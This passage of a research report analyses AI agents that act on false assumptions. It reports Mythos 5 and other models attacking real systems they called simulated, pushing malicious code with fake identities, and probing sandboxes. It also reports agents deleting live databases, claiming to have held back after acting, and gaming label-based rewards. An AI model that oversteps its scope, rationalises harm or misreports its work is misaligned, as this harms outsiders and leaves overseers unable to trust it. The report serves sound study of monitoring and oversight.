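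At the second point, when the model saw signs of reality, the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time whatever evidence it saw. At the earlier point, it did so roughly 74% to 89% of the time, again with little difference between conditions. In one continuation, the model wrote that this looked like the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

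Only an explicit statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. It never did so when a line in the tool output stated that the host was on the public internet and not emulated. In 22% of these continuations, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

The same kind of experiment gave different results for the other two models. The percentages in this table can't be compared between models, because the starting points and what counts as continuing differ.

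| Model | Change to the transcript | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| | Signs that the internet is real | about 45% |
| | Explicit statement that the host is real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| | Notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| | Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
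| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| | Real company's name replaced by an invented one | 100% |
| | Reasoning starts with a statement that the situation is real | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. By default, it assumed it had permission to attack anything it could reach that carried the target's name. Asked whether it was authorized, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorized it and whether the authorization covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no such authorization. Evidence about permission also changed what it did. This looks like an ordinary default error, except that the assumption was about permission instead of the computer.

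The research model's result undermines the most hopeful part of the first reading. The original run stopped when the model recognized a real company, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point, only 5.5% of the continuations stopped within ten actions. Others might have stopped later, but the original run had made the model look much more careful than it was. When told it could end a broken task without penalty, however, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

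Mythos 5's behavior is harder to interpret. If it acted because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that made it doubt this should have made it act less often. That didn't happen, which suggests that the belief was a justification for what it would have done anyway. But saying that a target "might be real" is compatible with thinking it very unlikely, and the explicit statement did stop the model. Mythos 5 may have been willing to act as long as it had any doubt that the target was real.

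That would still be a serious fault. In one follow-up conversation, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% to 2%. Even at 1%, it should have checked if attacking outsiders is at least 100 times as bad as stopping to ask, the ratio in the earlier database example. Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 25% that its target was a real company unconnected with the exercise.

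Another experiment suggests that a habit formed during the run also contributed. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When Mythos 5 read this reminder immediately before acting, it stopped 90% of the time. When one, two or three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped 55%, 45% and 40% of the time, respectively. This resembles Luchins's water-jar problems, where people found a method harder to drop after using it a few times.

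The continuations in these experiments kept the model's earlier actions, which may have encouraged similar ones. Another Claude model invented the tool results that followed, and language models labelled most of the outputs. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic also looked for hints of unspoken doubt, using tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained a signal that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such translations can be invented.

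### How other models behaved in similar situations

Anthropic gave eight other Claude models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of its own continuations, while the others did so in roughly 53% to 100%. The prompt and the evidence therefore didn't make a simulation the obvious conclusion or force the decision. But the newer Claude Opus 5, which always held back in the Mythos 5 transcript, almost never did at the point where the research model began to attack neighbouring machines.

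Putting one model into the middle of another's run is artificial, so Anthropic also built simulated exercises that the models attempted from the start. In the first, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the permitted scope. Actions such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system counted as severely harmful. The second gave the agent ordinary software and data work that it could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

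| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all the replications. It clearly was in the security exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did.

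In every run of the security exercise that involved severe harm, the models had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it dealt with as bots or actors.

This time the models were right, because the replication was a simulation. If it contained giveaways, such as messages from people that read as if a language model had written them, it was reasonable to conclude that it was fake. The software running the exercise also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in a fixed environment. The table is therefore better evidence of differences between models than of how often any of them would attack a real system.

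### The British incident, where internet access was intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in the same month. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

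In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Faults in the set-up may have contributed to this incident, although a false promise of isolation can hardly explain it. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think the task had no solution within its scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. UK AISI had not told them to avoid using the open internet against people, because it had not thought this necessary. In August, UK AISI could not tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

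AISI then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and questioned the model about it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

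The second finding is the stronger evidence that more than a false belief was involved, because the model's answer contradicted its excuse. It still isn't conclusive, since the model may not have considered the risk until someone asked about it directly, just as Opus 4.7 conceded that it lacked permission only when pressed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's investigation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree on why newer models behaved better. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested, and only improvements from better training would carry over to real work.

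The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's published results leave this kind of question open. Internal signs that a model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice appeared in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

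METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is independently investigating the four Anthropic incidents. It has access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In September, Anthropic said the initial agreement would run for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a separate project based solely on an internal risk report. For now, the diagnosis of the four incidents rests mainly on analysis by Anthropic, which made the models.

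### When a model thinks the scenario is fictional

Testers often worry that a model will behave better than usual if it suspects a test. These incidents show that it can also behave worse, and research at Google DeepMind suggests that this depends on what the model thinks the scenario is for.

The researchers ran the company's Gemini model in three sets of invented situations. In one, the model had to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, although some of the data was missing. A language model read Gemini's reasoning and classified what Gemini took the situation to be.

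Gemini acted unethically less often than its average when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a role-play without consequences. In some of its reasoning, it explicitly compared the situation to a capture-the-flag challenge. The two beliefs could also occur together. In one run, Gemini called the scenario a "classic AI ethics test", then manipulated the data and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle".

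Google DeepMind doubts that this was motivated reasoning. Evaluators usually judge a model by its actions, so it would gain little by putting an excuse in its thoughts unless it expected researchers to read them and forgive it. This is a good argument against an excuse meant for an audience, but a weaker one against the kind of bias Anthropic describes, in which the excuse removes the model's own objection to continuing. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, and deciding that the internet was simulated removed that objection.

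The Gemini results are correlations, so they don't show that seeing a puzzle caused the bad behaviour. They are still a reason for caution in calling a model malicious because of what it does in an obviously fictional scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from their own results. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. Both views can be right, since a model that does harm whenever it thinks a situation isn't real is dangerous if it is often wrong.

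### Habit, reasonable inference or justification?

A model's statement that "this is a simulation" can have at least three origins, and the wording can be identical in each case. The statement may be a habit from training, a reasonable inference from the prompt, or a justification for something the model was going to do anyway.

| Origin | Evidence for it in these incidents | Evidence against it |
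|---|---|---|
| Habit | Many training environments really are simulations, and reminders of the task's scope lost force after a few turns | Mythos 5 acted just as often when new evidence made it say that the target might be real |
| Reasonable inference | The prompt ruled out internet access, security exercises are often realistic, and some of the evidence did suggest a replica | The belief survived many contrary signs, and other models more often held back at the same point |
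| Justification | Mythos 5's statements changed with the evidence while its actions didn't, and it often withdrew its doubts when challenged | An explicit statement stopped it, and Anthropic found no sign that it knew its reasoning was misleading |

Limited evidence suggests that the habit came from training. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated. This behaviour became rarer as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded it. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

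The evidence suggests that the research model's belief did affect its actions, though the model formed that belief by reading the signs in a biased way. Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed it had permission. For Mythos 5, justification best explains the edited transcripts, but the explicit statement would not have stopped a model whose actions did not depend at all on whether its target was real. Mythos 5's actions still count as default errors under this report's definition, because they would have been acceptable in a sealed exercise and there was evidence available that this one was not sealed, but they are close to violations, which are deliberate.

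Changing the evidence is the best way to separate the three, as long as the tester changes more than one thing. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* illustrates this with an agent that deletes messages it should keep. If a clarifying instruction stops the deletions, the agent may have misunderstood. If it deletes more when its goals conflict with its operators' goals, misalignment becomes a better explanation.

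To test a suspected false belief, a tester could first remove the statement that supports it, here the claim that there is no internet access. If the agent then recognizes the real systems and stops, it was probably relying on the prompt. The tester could then restore the original prompt and gradually strengthen the evidence that the systems are real, recording what the agent says and does. If both change together, the belief probably affects the agent's actions. If only the words change, then probably either the belief is a justification or the agent requires far too much certainty before it will stop.

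A third change would keep the evidence the same but make the next step harmless, such as reading a public page instead of publishing a package. An agent that calls environments simulated out of habit should do so in both cases, while one looking for an excuse should do so more often when the next step is harmful. Each version needs many runs, because the research model's single decision to stop was atypical, occurring in about one continuation in 18.

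## Catching the failure in live use, and why oversight depends on it

In a test, the tester has changed the task and knows what the agent should notice. In live use, there is no unchanged version of the task to compare against, and usually nobody knows in advance which assumption is false. Supervisors therefore depend on the agent to stop when something is wrong, or on checks that catch the cases where it doesn't.

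### Do agents stop when they should?

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single change to the request, the data or the tools means the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

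The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, passed about 59% of the pairs, and 13 of the 17 models passed fewer than half. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. Developers have released newer models since.

Many of the changes, such as a missing detail, are visible in the request itself. Three of the eight kinds are closer to default errors because the agent discovers them only while working: a necessary tool keeps failing, sources contradict each other, or a file carries a warning such as a legal hold. The 1,637 runs with these changes ended as follows.

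| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped as it should | 62.6% |
| Went ahead after a tool had returned the evidence | 27.6% |
| Finished without ever reaching the evidence | 8.6% |
| Acted before the evidence could appear | 1.2% |

In 74% of the failures, the evidence was already in the agent's record. Liu and colleagues conclude that these are mostly failures of compliance, not awareness. That conclusion is too strong, because they counted evidence as observed as soon as a tool returned it. The second row would therefore include both agents that overlooked a warning and agents that understood it and carried on.

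The headline score also makes the agents look somewhat more dangerous than they were. Across all the tasks where the agent should stop, 17.8% of runs involved no harmful action but counted as failures because the agent didn't explain why it held back. If these runs counted as successes, the best model would pass 74.7% of the pairs. A few of the triggers are also debatable. In one task, location records put a user at two places 7 km apart within ten minutes. The benchmark treats this as impossible for a pedestrian, but a car can easily cover that distance, and some models suggested that the user was in transit.

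In a rarer failure, in 2.6% of runs, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. This worries me more for its effect on supervisors than for its frequency.

 A supervisor who reads only the final message would believe that nothing had happened.

Telling agents to be careful helps some models and harms others. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to verify the request and the tool results and to stop if anything was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash went from passing 40.1% of the pairs to passing 62.9%. Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. It refused or asked questions in 40.7% of the tasks it should simply have done, up from 18.8%.

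### Checks that need no base task

The easiest check is to have the agent list the facts an action depends on, and where it saw each one, before it does anything it can't undo. In the invented database example, one entry would be "this is a test database", and its only source would be the name of the settings file. A reader can see at once that the file's name doesn't establish this.

A source has to be about the right object and still be current. The software that Lin and colleagues use to score agents does not count an amount read from one charge as evidence about another, even if both are for $49.99. *Agents as Software* (2026) points out that an order can change after the agent has read it, and recommends rechecking such facts before acting on them. A checklist in *Prefix Executability* (2026) applies the same idea to whole plans by requiring every value that a step uses to come from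 the request, the starting state or an earlier step.

Asking an agent whether an action is justified is a poor substitute for checking what it does. When Lin and colleagues asked agents to allow, block or postpone a proposed action, the agents chose correctly in 77.9% to 97.7% of cases, depending on the model and harness. They succeeded in only 31.3% to 61.1% of cases when they had to establish the facts themselves and then take exactly one correct action. The second task has more steps that can go wrong, so unchecked assumptions explain only part of the difference.

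A program can check some facts without the agent's help. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads each proposed command, works out what must exist for it to run, and looks for those files, modules and names on the computer. Of 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent, 43.9% contained at least one call that relied on something that wasn't there. On 2,508 labelled actions, 94% of the program's warnings were correct, and its combined score implies that it caught about 72% of the bad calls. A check typically took 1.5 milliseconds. Shan and colleagues found the labelled actions by searching failed runs for error messages, so the share of correct warnings would probably be lower in ordinary work.

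Such a program would not have saved the orders in the invented example. The database "orders-live" exists, and the delete command is valid.

The harness can also enforce the order of steps. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), an agent without such a rule made 4.3% of its data changes before verification. With a rule that blocked these early changes, none of 467 changes came before verification, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The rule guarantees that verification happens, but not that the agent verifies the right thing. None of these studies shows how well an agent's own written list of facts would work.

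The next check is to have the agent predict a result and compare the prediction with the actual result. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) lists this comparison among the basic components of an agent. An agent that expected hundreds of INFO lines in the log files would have had a reason to question a count of zero. But a prediction is useful only if the usual and unusual situations would give different results. An agent that predicts "the deletion will succeed" will be right whether the database is live or a test one. If it instead predicts "the table has about 200 test orders", it can discover its mistake before deleting anything.

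The prediction may also be missing the same information as the plan. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that when a model predicts what a computer will return, a fixed summary of the computer's state can omit the fact that matters. No published work seems to measure how well failed predictions reveal unusual situations.

Repeated retries and unexplained zeros are easy to search for in a log. In the runs that Shan and colleagues studied, failed runs with at least one bad call averaged 5.3 bad calls, and successful runs averaged 3.1. This difference is a weaker signal than it looks because failed runs were also nearly twice as long (about 30 actions, against 16). In 30.3% of the cases they traced, the agent never successfully returned to the failed command. An alarm that waits for a second or third attempt can miss these cases.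 The figures cover only calls that fail visibly, so they don't show how often a suspicious zero precedes an error.

Replaying a recorded run with one piece of evidence changed takes more work, because someone has to simulate the tools. A deletion, for example, can't be repeated on the real system. The method is useful after an incident or a near miss, as the replays of Anthropic's incidents showed, but it can't stop the first error. It also needs many repetitions, because results can vary between runs. When Liu and colleagues ran the same tasks three times, the verdict on whether the agent had stopped correctly changed between runs in 16.2% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 37.3% for Kimi K2.5.

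Reading an agent's reasoning catches cases where the agent mentions a problem and then carries on. In one AgentAbstain run, GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analysed it anyway. Reading the reasoning helps little when the agent never mentions the problem, as in most of the failures examined in *AgentPerturb*. An agent's statements about what it believes are also unreliable, as Mythos 5's were. A monitor should therefore read the tool output too and flag evidence that the agent doesn't address in its reasoning.

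Reading a model's internal activity is the most demanding check, and most users of commercial models lack the access it requires. Anthropic's translations of Mythos 5's activity sometimes contradicted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. But there is no figure for how often this happens in ordinary work, so nobody can tell how many false alarms such a monitor would raise.

### Three losses of live data

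Three cases from 2026 show how these checks might have worked outside a laboratory. All three involve Anthropic's models, but that is not evidence of whether other companies' models do better.

In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes. It tried to fix a problem with its login details by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, which held the live data and its backups.

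In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, adds that the agent used an access token from an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's interface required no confirmation. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and hadn't checked the volume's ID or read the documentation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the story because part of it comes from the chatbot. It also reports that the company eventually got its data back.

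*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 reset all 22 database tables of a developer's personal website. The agent was using Prisma, a program that manages the structure of databases. Prisma compares two versions of a structure using a "shadow" database, which it clears first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma cleared the live data. The only account of the incident is the developer's, on Reddit.

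In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Here too, the only account is the user's, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment containing junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the working files they linked to.

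| Case | Probable default assumption | Evidence within reach | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The volume belongs only to staging | Railway's documentation and the volume's ID | A list of facts and sources, with no source for this one |
| Personal website | The database in the command is safe to clear | The address, and what Prisma does with a shadow database | A program that compares the address with a list of live databases |
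| Deleted files | The test folder contains only its own files | The junctions, which Windows marks in a folder listing | A prediction of which files the deletion would remove, compared with a full list |

The second column is partly guesswork, since no outsider has published the complete trajectories. The PocketOS case may also be partly a violation of the agent's instructions. The agent had been told not to run destructive commands unless asked, though the rule it quoted referred to Git.

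Choosing the right check is also easy once you know the cause. Catching these errors beforehand would have meant running that check on every similar deletion, and nearly all of those are harmless.

### Why most alerts are false

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose one action in 1,000 meets an atypical situation, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases while raising a false alarm on 5% of ordinary actions. In 100,000 actions, it would produce these results:

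| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical situation | 90 | 10 |
| Ordinary situation | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts are correct, or about 1.8%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. A 5% rate isn't especially pessimistic, since in AgentAbstain, Gemini 3 Flash stopped needlessly in 5.4% of the tasks it should have completed, and Opus 4.7 in 18.8%.

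Suppose that one action in 50 is irreversible, and the monitor checks only those. If atypical situations are as common among these actions as among the rest, the share of correct alerts is still 1.8%, but the number of alerts falls from 5,085 to about 102.

Each of these alerts is also worth more. With the losses from the earlier database example (1 for a pause, 100 for a wrong deletion), an alert that is right 1.8% of the time justifies a pause. Pausing at all 102 alerts causes a loss of 102 and avoids an expected loss of about 180. If a wrong action were only three times as harmful as a pause, the same alert would not be worth acting on.

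The check has to come before the action. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) notes that later tests and reviews can miss a silent failure, for example because no test covers the damaged data. If the action is irreversible, even a review that finds the damage comes too late.

Agents shouldn't decide which steps need this treatment. In AgentAbstain, the models were no better at stopping when the task would change data (58.5%) than when it only involved retrieving information (61.8%). A command's name can also mislead. The Prisma command was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison. It is safer to classify actions by what they can do with the access they have.

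*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) describes a gate that follows a similar principle. The gate prompts the user when the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and blocks the action when the evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing. Someone still has to define what evidence each kind of action needs, and that person may overlook the same exception as the agent.

### The argument for oversight

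A supervisor usually controls an agent by reading its reports, having someone review its work, giving it instructions and testing it beforehand. The case for treating default errors as a problem for oversight, and not just for reliability, is that one false assumption can weaken all four:

1. Reports written from a default assumption look normal.
2. Reviewers often share the assumption.
3. A new restriction is itself a departure from what the agent is used to.
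4. Good conduct in familiar tests may not carry over to unusual situations.

If all four hold, adding more of the same supervision helps less than it seems to, and supervisors need some checks that don't depend on the agent's assumption.

To illustrate the first premise, suppose an agent erases the live orders by mistake. It will report that it emptied the test database, and the report will read like a correct one. One objection is that supervisors can read the full record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The agents did not effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from their logs in any of these cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

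But an agent that deliberately oversteps often does something recognizably forbidden, while a default error may be a permitted command run on the wrong database, with no sign of doubt in the agent's reasoning. METR also concedes that companies may have missed or withheld more severe cases. The premise therefore holds for reports but only partly for full records, because those contain the database's address, which a reviewer could check.

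The weak performance of models that reviewed their own work in Zhang's invented worlds is evidence for the second premise. AgentAbstain suggests that different models also share blind spots. In 16 of its 263 task pairs, at least 16 of the 17 models handled the ordinary task correctly, but at most one stopped in the altered version.

Yet those 16 pairs are a small minority, and elsewhere the models often failed on different tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had nearly the same score, but of the 251 pairs that both completed, only Gemini passed 35 and only Opus passed 36. A second model could therefore catch many of the first one's errors, although the models in this test were doing tasks, not reviewing them. A human colleague who remembers changing the settings would do better still. The premise is strongest when the reviewer is another copy of the same model, or a person who sees only the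 agent's summary.

The third premise matters because supervisors often respond to a problem by adding a rule. In one AgentAbstain task, the user told the agent not to cancel a booking unless a verification succeeded, and the verification tool was broken. Of the seven models whose behaviour Liu and colleagues describe in detail, five cancelled anyway. GPT-5.5 tried the tool five times, got an error each time, and then cancelled. Opus 4.7 never called the tool and confirmed the user's identity another way.

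This is the weakest of the four premises. Agents do much better when someone tells them what is different, and a stated rule does that. Following new instructions is also a large part of what developers train models to do. And a supervisor can enforce many restrictions outside the model, as with the rule that blocked early changes to data. The remaining concern is rules that exist only as text, especially in long runs, where reminders can lose their effect after a few turns.

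Comparing the two tasks in each AgentAbstain pair gives some support to the fourth premise. Within a model, success on the ordinary task did not predict success on the altered one, and the average correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). A model can also pass a test by luck. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 from a simulated account that held less than $5,000. The transfers failed, so the models would have counted as safe in a test that checked only whether the money had moved.

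Taken broadly, though, the premise would count against every test, since no test covers every situation. Skill does carry over to some extent. In Singh and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 did well on both base and altered tasks. Tests should therefore include altered tasks, and a good record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of what an agent will do when one of its assumptions is false.

The argument's practical importance depends largely on the second premise, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of an agent's errors. If their misses are independent, two reviewers together miss 4% and three miss 0.8%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from an assumption they all share, two reviewers miss about 11% and three still miss about 10%. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would change almost nothing, but a program that compares the address with a list of live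 databases could catch some of the errors they all miss.

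## Reducing the failure and testing whether the fix works

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions, and the one that takes the most work is retraining the model. Either can raise success on altered tasks, but so can making the agent suspicious of everything. A tester therefore also has to try the fix on tasks it isn't meant to improve.

### Instructions to explore

Engländer and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b five versions of the Terminal-Bench prompt in their experiments with planted solutions. With the basic version, the agent interacted with the solution in 23.1% of runs. Telling it to explore its environment first raised this to 29.3%, and also asking it to be curious or to reflect on each result made little further difference. Telling it to explore and to investigate every file it found raised the rate to 37.1%.

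That last instruction covers the planted file itself, so the original tasks, which had no such file, are a better test of it. On those tasks, it raised success from 40.0% to 44.5%. The chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts hardly changed (66.3% to 67.5%), so the agent probably became more reliable on tasks it could already solve. The plain instruction to explore also improved results on the original versions of all three benchmarks, by 1.4 to 4.4 points.

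Timing seems to matter more than wording. When the agent first saw the solution, the experimenters inserted a message asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant, and interaction rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. In live use, nobody knows when that moment comes, but a harness can at least send such a reminder just before an irreversible command. A reminder of the task's scope also worked best at that point on Mythos 5.

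Instructions of this kind can backfire. A general warning made Claude Opus 4.7 refuse or question many tasks it should have done. *Drift-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which allowing the agent to ask for clarification did harm. When the agent didn't have that option, it got an empty result from its first call, moved on to the next part of the task and succeeded. When it could ask, it got the same empty result and gave up at once without asking anything. For false tool results, Yang and colleagues found the best balance with instructions to verify what a tool returns, which made agents adopt less false content from all three tools and largely preserved their accuracy when the tools were right.

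### More reasoning

Most reasoning models have a setting for how much they reason before each action. Raising it from low to high for gpt-oss-120b increased interaction with the planted solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. The agent also found the solution more often at the high setting, but that explains only part of the increase. Among the runs that found it, the share that interacted with it rose from 17.7% to 45.7%. On AppWorld, more reasoning made practically no difference, and the interaction rate never exceeded 0.5%.

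More reasoning also improves an agent in general. On the original Terminal-Bench tasks, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 18.8% to 44.5%. The task pairs built by Singh and colleagues show how much of the benefit reaches altered tasks. For each level of reasoning effort, the table gives the success rate on base tasks and then on altered ones:

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Change in adaptation gap from low to high (points) |
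|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | – | 85.4% → 41.5% | 91.4% → 53.8% | 94.5% → 61.9% | −11.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 75.0% → 22.2% | 78.6% → 29.4% | 84.2% → 35.3% | −3.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 83.0% → 65.5% | 90.1% → 72.7% | 92.7% → 74.7% | 91.8% → 70.8% | +3.6 |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini gained 20 points on altered tasks, where an assumption was false, but only 9 on base tasks. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored 4 points lower at high effort, though on 140 tasks that difference could be noise. Even with no reasoning, Kimi-2.6 solved more altered tasks than GPT-5.4-mini did at its highest setting, so choosing a different model can matter more than increasing reasoning effort.

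Making an agent's choices more random is not a substitute. Engländer and colleagues tried five settings of the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, and agents interacted with the solutions about as often at each one. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that varied sampling only changes what a model tries, not what it learns from the results.

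### Fewer specialised tools

Coding agents often have a file-editing tool as well as the command line. Engländer and colleagues removed the editor for two models in two harnesses, Terminus and SWE-agent. The agents then interacted with the planted solutions more often in all four combinations of model and harness. With gpt-oss-120b, the rate rose from 11.3% to 17.4% in Terminus and from 8.4% to 16.0% in SWE-agent. They suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing straight away, whereas an agent without one has to look around first.

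But all four combinations also solved fewer tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, success fell from 50.9% to 46.9% in Terminus and from 48.6% to 12.0% in SWE-agent. The paper's claim that the set-ups with the most curiosity also perform best on the original benchmarks holds for its prompts, but not for its tools. Removing a useful tool makes sense as an experiment on why agents overlook things, but it lowers task success too much to be a good remedy.

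### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 16 attempts at each task. They compared three training sets of 8,000 tasks each. One contained only ordinary tasks. In the other two, half the tasks were altered. One set's altered tasks were derived from ordinary tasks outside the set, and the other's from ordinary tasks within it.

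In two further experiments, the model had to label the purpose of each command as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. The last column of the table shows the adaptation gap as a share of base-task success.

| Training | Base tasks | Altered tasks | Gap (points) | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
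| Half altered, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| Half altered, from the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| The same, with labels added after training | 61.3% | 32.6% | 28.7 | 47% |
| The same, with labels during training | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

Ordinary training widened the gap in points but left the relative loss unchanged at four fifths of the model's successes. Training on altered tasks reduced that share to about half without lowering performance on base tasks. It hardly mattered whether the altered tasks came from the same ordinary tasks, since the results differed by 2 points, which is well within the noise.

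Success on altered tasks rose from 29.5% to 37.9% when the model used the labels throughout training. However, the prompt that introduced the labels also advised the model to diagnose a problem when an assumption appeared false and to change course when its approach was blocked. Singh and colleagues did not test this advice without the labels, so it may have caused much of the improvement.

ECHO, a method that also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, achieved almost as much using only ordinary tasks, raising success on altered tasks to 26.3%. Perhaps learning to predict a command's output makes a model better at detecting unexpected output. Singh and colleagues did not try training with ECHO on altered tasks, which seems the obvious next experiment.

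### Why rewarding the labels added little

If diagnosing and revising help, it seems natural to reward them directly. Singh and colleagues tried three such rewards on top of the reward for success:

| Reward | Effect on behaviour | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond success | Diagnosed or revised soon after 31.5% of failures | 37.9% |
| Recovering from an error and verifying the result | Final checks rose from 49.4% to 87.3% of runs | 38.0% |
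| Trying new fixes after a labelled diagnosis | Diagnosed or revised soon after 88.2% of failures | 25.1% |
| Trying new fixes, verifying and declaring completion | Diagnosed or revised soon after 84.7% of failures | 38.8% |

The model learned to do what the rewards measured, but it solved hardly any more of the altered tasks, and with one reward it solved far fewer. The rewards depended on labels, commands and error codes. Nothing checked whether a diagnosis was correct, so a model could earn credit by writing "diagnose" and then trying any new command that changed something.

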